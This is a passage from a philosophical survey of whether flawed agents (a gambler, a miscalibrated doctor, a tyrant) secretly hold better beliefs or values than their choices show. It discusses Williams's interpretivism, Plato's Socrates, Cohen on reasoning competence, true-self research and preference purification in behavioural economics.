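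The two explanations always give an action the same expected value, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose Karl thinks he has a 90% chance of catching the notes if he hits the seesaw. On the ordinary interpretation, he divides that 90% between ordinary worlds and bubble worlds in the ratio 999 to 1. Being rich is worth 100 to him in an ordinary world and nothing in a bubble world, so catching the notes is worth 99.9 on average. The bubble interpretation swaps both the credences and the utilities between the two kinds of world, so the average is still 99.9. If missing the notes is worth nothing, hitting the seesaw is worth 0.9 × 99.9, or about 90, on both interpretations.

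New evidence doesn't help, because anything Karl could see from where he stands would be equally true in an ordinary world and in a bubble world that matches it nearby. The evidence rules out both worlds or neither, so updating by conditionalization leaves the ratio of his credences in them unchanged. Lewis sketched the general result in 1984, and Williams proves it for every choice Karl might face and all the evidence he might get. Lewis's sketch fails under causal decision theory, which Lewis favoured. That theory evaluates an act using the agent's credences in different causal backgrounds, so Williams repairs the sketch by swapping whole backgrounds instead of single worlds.

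The size of the bubble depends on what counts as Karl's evidence. If he can literally see that there are stars, the bubble has to include them, but it still ends somewhere. If consistency were all that mattered, there would be no fact about whether Karl believes in anything outside the bubble.

### Emeralds and unseen places

Williams rules out the bubble interpretation with norms about evidence and value. Suppose you have examined five hundred emeralds and found them all green. They are also all "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. On Williams's version of the definition, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and first observed after it. With suitable priors, you could consistently expect every emerald to be grue, and so expect those first observed after that date to be blue. But most people think your evidence is a reason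 to expect green emeralds and no reason to expect grue ones. An interpretation on which you expect green emeralds therefore represents you as more reasonable.

The bubble interpretation fails in the same way. Everywhere Karl has been, the world extended beyond the point where he stopped looking, so he has no reason to expect it to end just beyond his reach. He also has no good reason to stop caring about his sister if she moves abroad. An interpretation on which he believes in distant places and cares what happens there fits his behaviour equally well and presents him as more responsive to good reasons.

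In this limited respect, the theory does attribute something ideal to flawed agents. The bubble prior is coherent, but Williams doesn't attribute it to anyone whose behaviour also fits a sensible prior. But his argument depends on a disputed view of evidence. Many Bayesians hold that all coherent priors are equally reasonable, so they can't object to the bubble interpretation for having an unreasonable prior.

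In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers suspects that norms of this kind are "overkill". Suppose Karl can perceive distances of up to 100 metres. If his thoughts take the idea of a metre from his perceptions, he can think of something 200 metres away by adding shorter distances together. He can then have definite beliefs about things beyond the range of his perception, whether or not he is reasonable. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) answers that his own account of perception probably can't supply the idea of a metre that Chalmers needs. Another relation could match "a metre apart" everywhere within Karl's range and differ from it only beyond that range. Karl's perceptions seem to have the function of detecting that relation just as much as the real one. Extending the range to everywhere his ancestors lived wouldn't help, because they never encountered the difference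 either.

Neither of them has a finished account of how perception gives thoughts their content. If Chalmers's approach works, we can rule out the bubble without assuming that Karl has sensible priors, so we lose even this modest reason for attributing such priors to him.

Chalmers also points out that we can easily imagine people with no morals, and almost as easily people who never learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who can't draw the simplest logical conclusions or who never acts to get what she wants. He takes this as evidence that logic and means-end reasoning matter much more to how we think about agents than morality or learning from experience. He also doubts that morality and learning help determine what an agent's thoughts are about, though he grants that a proper argument for this would take more work. But Williams can allow for the first two kinds of people,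 since their behaviour might rule out any more reasonable interpretation. Chalmers's point is a stronger objection to the idea that we should look for good values in everyone before we accept that some people have bad ones.

### Utilitas and Kantopia

The theory can be applied to moral concepts. In *moral twin earth*, a thought experiment from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, two communities use a moral word in similar ways but apply it to different acts. Williams's version, in *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018), has two communities called Utilitas and Kantopia. The citizens of Utilitas blame people who fail to produce as much pleasure as they could, while the citizens of Kantopia blame people who act in ways they could not will everyone to act. Each citizen has a concept, W, and blames people for acts she judges to be W.

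A Kantopian thinks it is W to kill one innocent person to save many, and a citizen of Utilitas thinks it is not. Most readers feel that the two disagree. But if W stood for whatever each community applies it to, they would be talking about different things, and both could be right. Williams wants to explain how they can be thinking about the same thing. For illustration, he assumes that the Kantopians are right, so that an act is wrong if it breaks Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only as one could will everyone to act. His argument has the same form if some other moral theory is correct.

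He applies it to Sally, who judges that Harry's cheating in an exam is W and blames him for it. She also judges that Harry's tactical voting is not W, and doesn't blame him for that. The argument runs as follows:

1. Sally's judgment that an act is W makes her blame the person who did it, unless she thinks they had an excuse. Her judgment that an act is not W stops her from blaming them.
2. The correct interpretation makes Sally as responsive to reasons as possible overall. Williams assumes that it also makes the most sense of the link between W and blame, because nothing else about how she uses W outweighs that link.
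3. A reasonable person who judges that an act is wrong and unexcused directly blames whoever did it. She would not do so directly on judging that the act had some feature that can be present without wrongness.
4. A reasonable person who judges that an act is not wrong withholds blame. She would not do so merely on judging that the act lacked some feature that wrong acts can also lack.
5. W must therefore stand for wrongness.

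The third step excludes "fails to produce the most pleasure" as the meaning of W, since Williams assumes that an act can fail to do so without being wrong. The fourth excludes meanings that are too narrow, such as "deceptive in pursuit of self-interest". If Sally had judged only that Harry's vote was not deceptive, the vote might still have been wrong in some other way, so she would have had no reason to let him off.

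Now suppose that Sally is a utilitarian. She has thought about many cases, argued with friends and family, and concluded that to be wrong is to fail to produce the most pleasure. On Williams's assumption she is mistaken, but she reached her view responsibly. She infers from the lost pleasure that Harry's cheating was wrong, and blames him for its being wrong. We could make her moral theory true by taking W to mean "fails to produce the most pleasure". But then she would be blaming people directly for failing to produce the most pleasure, which doesn't deserve blame, so we would be making her more accurate but less reasonable. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams says he puts reasonableness first because we interpret people partly to find out whom we can reason with, and someone who is right by pure luck may not respond to reasons at all.

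The argument doesn't settle every case. Williams describes another woman, Suzy, who infers "this is W" directly from "this doesn't produce the most pleasure". She didn't arrive at this connection by reflection and isn't open to giving it up. The way she forms her judgments is unreasonable if W means wrongness, and the way she blames people is unreasonable if it means a shortfall of pleasure. Williams sees no principled way to rank the two faults, so he concludes that her concept doesn't definitely refer to wrongness.

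He also considers Sarpek, a Klingon (a warrior alien from *Star Trek*), who cares about personal honour and blames people for acts of mercy. If a misleading upbringing justified Sarpek's opinions, he is like Sally and is thinking about wrongness, even though he is mistaken about nearly all of it. If his opinions are unreasonable as well as false, he may be more like Suzy.

### Thinking about wrongness without knowing what is wrong

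The argument shows at most that Sally's concept refers to wrongness, not that she knows what wrongness is. On Williams's assumption, she has a false belief about what it is. People who thought water was an element were likewise thinking about water, which is why their belief was false. Sally may still know that many particular acts are wrong, such as Harry's cheating. But when she judges that killing one innocent person to save many is not wrong, she is mistaken about wrongness, and it would be odd to say she secretly knows better.

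Referring to wrongness is also different from caring about it. Williams's argument concerns the link between judging and blaming, and he leaves open whether someone who judges an act wrong must be at all inclined to avoid it. Suppose the gambler decides that parents may risk the rent if they feel lucky. If her concept works like Sally's, she has a false belief about what is wrong. This does not show that she secretly knows it is wrong to risk the rent, or that she secretly wants to take the money home.

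Reference does provide a sense in which she could be corrected. If she changes her mind, she will have found a better answer to a question she was already asking, rather than changed the subject. This makes the ideal as counterfactual more plausible, because the corrected opinion would bear on her present one, but it doesn't support the ideal as possessed.

### Detecting a number and believing it

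Williams wants to deny beliefs to some machines that behave like people. The standard example is Blockhead, an imaginary robot that looks up every response in a gigantic table. In his book, Williams excluded Blockhead by requiring a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz (2021) objected that a creature whose brain was one tangled network, without separate states, could surely still believe that there was a tomato in front of it. Williams conceded this and revised his theory so that we interpret each creature in whatever way suits its inner organisation. He thinks that this still excludes Blockhead.

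Williams's original theory has another problem because it assigns contents to inner states themselves. Suppose that throughout Sally's life, seeing a lion has put her brain in a certain state, which made her run. One day a pebble triggers that state, and she reaches for the pebble, feeling no fear and having no image of a lion. The theory seems to imply that for a moment Sally secretly believed a lion was there. Pautz thinks this is impossible, since nothing in Sally's experience or dispositions fits the belief.

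If he is right, a doctor can't have a correct prior that never shows in her experience or behaviour, and Lewis's defective calculator is a poor model for belief. His argument would not rule out a correct prior in a doctor who prescribes as if the disease were common but feels uneasy about doing so, or gives the right figure when a student asks, because the prior would show in her unease or her answer.

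Pautz's sand example is closer to the doctor's case. He imagines a Sally who has no language, and whose brain contains a mechanism that responds only to exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand. When that many are in front of her, she sees a lot of sand and scratches her head without knowing why. Pautz denies that she believes there are 1,920,762,973 grains, and he argues that no human could believe such a thing without a language. Williams disagrees that such beliefs require language. He describes a creature that remembers each sheep entering a pen, shuts the gate after the eleventh, and changes the number it wants as the flock changes. He thinks such a creature could have beliefs about far larger numbers if its memory were good enough.

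In the sheep example, the number is connected to what the creature remembers and wants, while in the sand example it is connected only to a scratch. Many readers will think this difference matters more than language does. The difference also suggests that a reflex in the doctor's brain that happened to track the 1% figure would not be a belief about how common the disease is, unless she could also use the figure in betting, planning or explaining herself.

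### When the prior really is bad

The theory can handle people whose evidence misled them. Williams discusses a world in which a demon with a tennis racquet knocks balls about so that red ones always seem to turn upwards. Sally concludes that all red balls turn upwards, and Williams counts her false belief as justified because she reasoned well from biased data. Similarly, the experience of the doctor who trained at the specialist hospital supported her prior of 29%, so attributing the correct 1% to her would not make her more reasonable.

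A doctor who has spent twenty years in an ordinary clinic is harder to interpret. Suppose she treats even untested patients aggressively. Either she has a biased prior of about 29%, despite all she has seen, or she has the correct prior and cares very little about harming healthy people. If she prescribes less after we show her a table of how common the disease is, she must have had the biased prior, because a doctor with the correct prior would learn nothing new from the table. Williams's theory gets this right because it takes account of how she would respond to evidence she hasn't yet seen.

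But suppose the table makes no difference to her. She might already have the correct prior, along with her unusual values, or she might have a prior so bad that neither the table nor twenty years of patients can shift it. If we think odd values are a smaller failing than ignoring so much evidence, we have to choose the first interpretation, on which her beliefs are faultless and she knows how rare the disease is. That seems to overrate her judgment of probabilities and is perhaps unfair to her as a person, as Thagard and Nisbett warned. If we think the two failings are equally serious, the theory may give no definite answer, as with Suzy.

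Her statements would usually decide the matter. If she tells students that a third of these patients are ill, and bets accordingly, we can credit her with the correct prior only by supposing that she is lying and throwing away money. The risk of giving an agent too much credit is therefore greatest when it can't talk or bet, or when we have seen its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Williams also accepts that someone who only wants to predict an agent may reasonably interpret it by other rules.

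Timothy Williamson has proposed a rival theory on which the correct interpretation is the one that gives the agent the most knowledge. This seems more favorable to the gambler's friends. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, takes a middle course and argues that we should interpret people as having the habits of thought best suited to gaining knowledge. Checking the station timetable is a better habit than eavesdropping on the staff, but the timetable is sometimes wrong, so a person can have good habits and still not know a particular thing. On this view, we might credit the specialist doctor with a sound way of learning how common diseases are, even though it led her to the wrong figure.

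### Taking reasons for granted

Williams uses facts about what people have reason to believe and do to explain what they believe and want. Chalmers thinks that if the aim is to explain how minds fit into the natural world, Williams must also say which features make a state rational, without using words like "ought" or "justified", and that there may be no such features. Chalmers prefers to give each concept whatever content makes certain key inferences valid, because validity is a matter of preserving truth and doesn't depend on what anyone ought to think. Williams replies that this requires a general way of identifying the key inferences for every concept that any thinker could have. Williams has no way of identifying them, even for "cat" or "game", though Chalmers believes he can identify them for "cat".

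Williams's procedure is not circular, because it starts from facts about what various kinds of evidence would justify, and we can state those facts without first knowing what Sally believes. It is not obvious that a theory of the mind has to start from physics alone. But starting from facts about justification does limit what we can prove with the theory. If someone doubts that any prior is better than the rest, we can't answer her by pointing out that the best interpretation of Karl gives him a good prior, because we counted it as the best partly for that reason.

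The argument about wrongness likewise assumes that some acts really are wrong, though Williams takes no side on what kind of fact that is. He also assumes that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever they want. Some philosophers, including Peter Railton and Richard Boyd, hold that moral reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. If they are right, Williams says, his conclusion covers only agents who share those aims. He adds that our theories of justification suit human beings, and that we have no ready-made account of what would be rational for an alien mind. An alien without the relevant aims might link a concept to blame exactly as Sally does and still not be thinking about wrongness.

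## The claim that flawed agents already know better

The theories of interpretation described so far only partly support the gambler's friends. Plato's Socrates went much further, arguing that everyone already wants what is really good, even a tyrant who murders his rivals. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar claim about reasoning, that ordinary people already have the correct principles even when they give wrong answers in experiments. Both men blamed the mistakes on something other than the agent's values or principles.

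### Tyrants who do not do what they want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a young man called Polus admires orators because, like tyrants, they can kill, banish or rob anyone they want. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want. Polus finds this outrageous, so Socrates argues for it in steps:

1. Someone who does one thing for the sake of another wants the second thing, not the first. A patient who swallows unpleasant medicine wants health, and a merchant who makes a dangerous voyage wants wealth.
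2. Many things are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as walking, sailing, sticks and stones. People do things of this kind for the sake of good things.
3. Killing, banishing and confiscating are no different. People do them because they suppose that they will be better off.
4. A tyrant therefore wants to kill a rival if it benefits him, and does not want to if it harms him.
5. Suppose it does harm him, though he thinks it won't. Then he does what he thinks best, but not what he wants.

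This leaves open whether killing harms the tyrant. Socrates argues later in the dialogue that it does, because injustice is the worst condition a soul can be in.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that nobody desires bad things as such. Some people who seem to desire them think they are good, and Socrates says these people really desire the good. Others, according to Meno, know the things will harm them. Socrates replies that anyone who knows this also knows that the harm will make him miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. In *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, Rachel Barney considers the objection that a person can want something she knows will make her unhappy without wanting the unhappiness. A gambler may be like this if she can see as she bets that she will regret it.

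### Wanting whatever is good

Barney finds two claims in these dialogues: that people desire only what they take to be good, and that they desire only what really is good. The first is fairly plausible. The second seems to imply that a tyrant has no desire to commit a murder that will harm him, which makes it hard to explain why he commits it.

The fourth step of the *Gorgias* argument appears to slide from one claim to the other. Barney imagines putting this step to Archelaus, the Macedonian tyrant whom Polus admires. Archelaus might well agree that if killing a rival doesn't benefit him, he doesn't want to do it, but he would mean that he wouldn't want to if he thought the killing wouldn't benefit him. Socrates instead concludes that Archelaus lacks the desire now if the killing will not in fact benefit him.

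The argument fails because wanting whatever is good is different from wanting a particular thing that is good. Suppose a visitor wants to eat at the best restaurant in Chinatown, which is a small place she has never heard of. It doesn't follow that she wants to eat there, and she may already have booked a table somewhere else. In the same way, the gambler may want whatever is best without wanting to take the rent home, even if taking the rent home is best. The doctor may want her estimate to match the true frequency of the disease, which is 1%, but wanting this doesn't change her estimate from 29%.

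Still, the general want gives the visitor a reason to change her booking when a friend tells her about the small place, and it means that a tyrant who ruins his own life has failed by a standard he accepts. Barney thinks this is roughly what Plato meant. On her reading, people who desire something are trying to get something right, and the tyrant "does not want as he wants to want". He really desires the murder, but it isn't what he most deeply wants.

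This reading depends on what "good" means. Milton's Satan declares, "Evil be thou my Good", and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered that we can still ask him what is good about it. Satan might say that evil preserves his liberty. But if liberty, pleasure and surprise all count as goods, the claim that people desire only what they take to be good could mean only that they desire what attracts them. Barney replies that, for Plato, we desire things because we think they are good, and we can be mistaken about that. Thomas Hobbes held the reverse, that we call things good because we desire them, so there is nothing for our desires to get wrong.

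Socrates' argument also concerns the agent's own good. Gottfried Heinemann's notes on *Grg. 466A-468E* observe that the words "for us" appear only in the third step, and that if they change the meaning of "good", Socrates is deceiving Polus. Without the later argument that injustice harms the unjust, Socrates would have shown at most that the gambler wants what is good for her. Her friends think she really cares about her children's home, which is a different final value from her own good.

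### What Polus would say on reflection

Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire* (2024), defend a more ambitious reading, in which what a person wants, in Socrates' sense, is what would seem best to her if she made everything she already thinks and desires consistent. Socrates treats beliefs the same way. When Polus asks whether doing what one sees fit is great power, Socrates answers that Polus himself says it isn't, and Polus protests that he certainly says it is. Brown and Shaw compare Socrates' answer to telling a friend who scorns a colleague he has cherished for years, "You do not really think that!"

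They insist that such wants are actual and not merely counterfactual, because the person already has the attitudes that would lead her to the conclusion. This fits the gambler quite well. If she has worried about the rent all month and despises parents who gamble, her friends have evidence about what she thinks and feels now, and aren't just predicting what a better person would want. But that evidence supports the attitudes she would reason from more directly than it supports the conclusion. The conclusion is close to what Jago calls a commitment, something she would have to accept unless she gave up one of her other judgments.

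Which judgment she would give up matters a great deal. On Brown and Shaw's reconstruction, Polus has agreed to four claims that cannot all be true:

- Power is the ability to do what one wants.
- Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.
- Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the agent.
- Power is good for whoever has it.

Socrates persuades Polus to drop the second belief. Polus could also have restored consistency by dropping the fourth and admitting that power is sometimes bad for fools. We can't tell from consistency alone which of the two he "really" believes.

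Brown and Shaw answer that Socrates relies on experience as well as consistency. He has examined many people and always found that they share beliefs and desires that survive reflection and conflict with injustice. He expects the next person to be the same. Brown and Shaw grant that he could be wrong, since he hasn't examined everyone. A tyrant whose attitudes were thoroughly consistent and cruel would have no hidden desire to be just, and the argument doesn't show that such a person is impossible.

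### Cohen on the rules of reasoning

Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, asked what entitles psychologists to mark their subjects' answers wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call an answer a fallacy, an experimenter needs a correct principle of reasoning that the answer breaks.
2. Neither natural science nor mathematical proof can establish such principles. They get their authority from people's intuitions about which inferences are good, once someone has organised those intuitions into a system.
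3. A psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason must predict the same intuitions.
4. The theory must therefore credit ordinary people with the correct principles.

The argument relies on Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, the rules of a language that a speaker has internalised, and *performance*, what the speaker actually says and judges. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher 1999) illustrates it with the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." This may well be grammatical, though it sounds like nonsense. It means that the thing he wanted cost a certain sum, and what that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Our short-term memory cannot keep track of the nested clauses, so we reject a sentence that our own grammar allows.

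Cohen thought that many errors of reasoning were like this. He sorted the experiments into four groups. Some reveal real illusions, in which something interferes with the subjects' sound competence in reasoning. Others only test whether the subjects have learned some mathematics or science. In the remaining two groups, the subjects commit no fallacy, because the experimenters have either misapplied the right principle or applied the wrong one.

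An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, described by Samuels and colleagues, tests this claim well. One group of subjects read that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For the other group, the numbers were reversed. Everyone then estimated the chance that a man whose description was drawn at random was an engineer. The description of "Dick" gave his age and family and called him able, motivated and popular, which fits both professions equally well. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior should equal the prior, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer in both groups was 50%. But when subjects were given no description of the man, the medians were exactly 30% and 70%.

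This evidence is about as favourable to Cohen as any. The subjects had the right prior and used it when nothing distracted them, so it is natural to say that they still had it when they read about Dick but failed to apply it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross concluded instead that people's grasp of base rates must be very weak if useless information can stop them from using them. Both descriptions may be true. Either way, the experimenters had just told the subjects the prior, whereas nobody had told our doctor.

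Cohen's defenders can also say that the subjects were entitled to their own priors. Samuels and colleagues agree that a prior need not equal the base rate an experimenter announces. But this defense is weak in Dick's case, because the subjects' other answers show that they accepted the announced rates, and his description gave them no reason to depart from those rates.

The same authors think the excuse fails completely for the story of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Of subjects with no training in statistics, 89% judged her more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school, 85% made the same mistake.

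### Could the competence itself be faulty?

*Individual Differences in Reasoning* describes performance errors as temporary lapses, such as lapses of attention or memory. An error that 85% of trained students make on the same question hardly looks like a temporary lapse. Cohen could compare it with an optical illusion, which fools almost everyone even though nothing is wrong with their idea of length. But then we need a way to distinguish people who have the correct rule but are misled from people who have the wrong rule. Otherwise we could call any error, however common, a performance error.

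Cohen's claim drew a lot of criticism. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed his article with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky and Stich, and one by Evans and Pollard titled *On defining rationality unreasonably*.

Samuels, Stich and Faucher object to the comparison between reasoning and language. A French speaker and a Chinese speaker have internalised different grammars, and it makes no sense to ask which grammar is correct. But if two people have internalised different rules for reasoning, it does seem to make sense to ask whose rules are better. A person's reasoning competence could then be faulty, and she could reach wrong answers by applying it correctly.

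A gambler may find it obvious that a number is due, even after thinking it over carefully. Stich and Nisbett had argued in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy in this way. If principles of reasoning get their authority from the intuitions of the people who use them, the fallacy would seem to be correct reasoning for her. Cohen would presumably answer that it conflicts with her other intuitions, for instance that past spins of a wheel don't affect the next one. Perhaps it does, but we would have to find that out about her, and his argument was supposed to apply to everyone without our having to check.

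Edward Stein describes a different view, which he calls the Standard Picture, in which the norms derive from logic, probability theory and other formal theories. Whether people's competence meets them is therefore an open question. Samuels and colleagues doubt that the derivation is straightforward. It is a theorem of probability theory that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, but the theorem doesn't mention what anyone ought to think. Logic has a similar gap, since someone who notices that her beliefs imply an absurd conclusion may do better to give up one of them than to accept the conclusion. This lends some support to Cohen's second step, because something besides mathematics has to connect the formal theories to our thinking.

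Some philosophers judge methods of reasoning by their results, such as how often they lead to true beliefs, rather than by intuition. By that standard, a doctor who ignores base rates reasons badly even if her reasoning feels natural to her, because many of the patients she thinks are ill will be healthy.

Other experiments support Cohen more. Gerd Gigerenzer, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people reason much better about probabilities when the question concerns frequencies, such as how many people out of a thousand. In an audience at Harvard Medical School, 45% answered 95% to the question about a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and only 18% came close to the correct 2%. Some of those who failed may have been able to solve the problem if it had been put in terms of frequencies. That would be a reason to credit them with a competence, but it would not show that they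 already believed the answer was 2%.

Even if Cohen is right, his conclusion is only about principles of reasoning. The doctor from the specialist hospital could have faultless principles and still have the wrong prior, and we couldn't learn what she cares about from those principles. Economists make a similar assumption about values when they suppose that a person who makes inconsistent choices has a consistent underlying preference.

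### Seeing goodness deep inside people

People often credit flawed agents with better values than their behavior shows, whether or not they are right to. Many readers of *A Christmas Carol* feel that Scrooge discovers his true nature when he becomes generous, though he was a miser for far longer.

*Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) tested this habit. Subjects considered people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse, and judged how far the change reflected the person's "true self". They were more likely to see the true self in changes they considered good. Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies in 2025 with similar results. FORRT's catalogue entry for the paper gives the main effect, measured by partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1), as 0.39 in the original and 0.20 in the repetition. The second figure is about half the first but still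 large by the usual conventions.

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found the belief that people's true selves are good even among people with a low opinion of humanity, and in all four countries they compared: the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Vanity alone doesn't seem to explain the belief. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Ophelia Deroy suggested that it might come from people's inflated view of their own abilities, but Nina Strohminger replied that people view others' true selves just as favorably.

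Such wide agreement would be evidence that people really are good deep down only if observers were less likely to make that judgment when it was false, and another finding suggests that they are not. Newman and colleagues found that observers' own moral values influence what they take someone's true self to be. In one case, a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but feels attracted to other men. Liberals tended to assign the attraction to his true self, while conservatives tended to assign the belief. Both groups had the same information about him, but their own values led them to conclusions that can't both be right.

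This doesn't prove that either group was wrong about him. A biased judge can reach the correct verdict, and Davidson argued that all interpreters have to start from their own view of what is true and good. But it does mean that when the gambler's friends say that deep down she wants to take the money home, their confidence is poor evidence for it, since they would probably say the same of a stranger. Something particular about her, such as her asking a casino to bar her last spring, would be better evidence. People who speak of a true self also may not mean to describe the values someone has now. They may mean the person she could be at her best, in which case they are expressing hope or encouragement.

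### Assuming that others know what we know

People also tend to credit others with knowledge, and this habit has a better foundation. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. An observer attributing knowledge can use her own picture of the world and mark which parts the other person shares, but to attribute a belief she has to store the other person's picture as well.

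Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, worked out when the cheaper method is the better one. In their simulation, someone puts an apple in one of three boxes, and an actor later looks for it. In the version they examine most closely, the actor has a 20% chance of seeing where the apple goes. There is a 5% chance that the apple then moves to a random box, possibly the same one, without the actor noticing. An observer sees everything and has to predict where the actor will look, but can store only a limited note about the situation. The best note Z is the one that

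maximises I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C.

Here, I measures how much information one variable gives about another. X is what the observer sees of the actor's situation, S is where the apple really is, Y is the box the actor chooses, and C is the observer's capacity. The condition on S matters because the observer already knows where the apple is and gains only from information beyond that.

Observers with little capacity did best with a note that records only whether the actor knows where the apple is. With the figures above, a perfect note of this kind takes about 0.70 bits on average (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss), while a perfect note of the actor's belief takes about 1.04. Observers with more capacity could represent beliefs, but when unseen moves were rare, they tended to do so only after such a move. In control simulations, where observers had to use extra capacity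 to find out where the apple was, tracking only whether the actor knew lost its advantage.

When the actor had a false belief, the low-capacity observer wrongly treated him as ignorant and expected him to try any of the boxes. It made the same prediction when the apple left its box and then returned, though the actor's belief was true again. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make similar errors in experiments with this structure. Young children instead expect the actor to look where the apple really is, and Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that their model doesn't fully explain this. Adults answer questions about what someone knows at least as fast as questions about what he believes, which would be surprising if they had to work out the belief first. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026), a rebuttal in *Mind & Language*, argues that the animal evidence fits the attribution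 of beliefs better.

Unlike the judgments about true selves, these attributions depend on whether the other person was in a position to see the fact. They are usually right when people share their surroundings and false beliefs are rare. In the main version of the simulation, only 1% of rounds have the apple move after the actor has seen it. Where unseen moves are common and actors usually see the first hiding place, the best observers track beliefs instead.

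False beliefs about probability are common. The Harvard audience had just read how common the disease was, so an observer relying on this method would credit them with knowing the figure and might expect them to use it. But fewer than one in five came close to the right answer.

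## True preferences beneath mistaken choices

Economists usually judge a policy by how far it gives people what they prefer, and they infer what people prefer from what they choose. This inference works only if people choose consistently, but behavioural economists have found many situations in which people's choices change with details that seem irrelevant to their interests, such as the layout of a shop or the time of day.

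Many behavioural economists respond by treating some of these choices as mistakes. They suppose that a person who chooses inconsistently still has a consistent *latent preference*, which she would act on if nothing distorted her reasoning, and that policy should serve that preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) traces the idea through several theories and argues that it rests on an implausible picture of the mind. If purification works, the gambler's friends could be right about what she really wants even as she places the bet.

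### Better off by whose judgement?

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote the book *Nudge*, imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there. Sunstein and Thaler think she should choose the layout that makes her customers better off, "as judged by themselves". But their choices change with the layout, so she can't simply look at what they choose. Sunstein and Thaler therefore appeal to what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

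This helps the director only if such improved customers would choose the same food wherever she put it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a similar case from Sunstein. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap, basic health plan, and she prefers it to the alternatives. In a parallel world the default is an expensive, comprehensive plan, and she prefers that one. Mary is content by her own judgement in both worlds, and she isn't obviously confused in either.

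### Correcting a patient's choices

Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a more exact method in 2001. They had in mind a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and who has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. The doctor collects the patient's answers, which are hypothetical choices between gambles over states of health.
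2. She fits *cumulative prospect theory* to them. This is a psychological model that adds two things to expected utility theory: a function that turns each probability into a *decision weight*, and a measure of *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.
3. She keeps the utilities from the fitted model, but puts the real probabilities back in place of the decision weights and removes the loss aversion.
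4. She picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows what the third step does. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose first between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
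| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, which violates expected utility theory. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you choose, so only the first eleven tickets can matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. A consistent person therefore chooses either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

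Suppose the fitted model assigns a woman a utility of 0 for nothing, 100 for $500,000 and 130 for $2,500,000. Suppose she also treats a 99% chance as if it were 91%, an 11% chance as 20% and a 10% chance as 19%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. The model applies the weights to her chance of winning *at least* a given amount, so the extra 30 for the larger prize is multiplied by 19%, the weight for a 10% chance.

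| | With her decision weights | With the real probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.91 × 100 + 0.19 × 30 = 96.7 | 0.99 × 100 + 0.10 × 30 = 102 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.11 × 100 = 11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.19 × 130 = 24.7 | 0.10 × 130 = 13 |

Her weights lead her to choose Gambles 1 and 4. After the correction she should take 2 and 4, so her mistake was choosing the certain $500,000 in Gamble 1. But if we lower her utility for the larger prize from 130 to 108, she still chooses 1 and 4, while after the correction she should take 1 and 3. Her mistake would then be choosing Gamble 4 instead of Gamble 3.

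Savage, who had chosen Gambles 1 and 4 himself, reached the second conclusion by a different route. He asked himself whether he would swap a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, and decided that choosing Gamble 4 had been an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had only found a third preference and trusted it more than the other two. Someone else might reflect in a different order and end up with Gamble 2.

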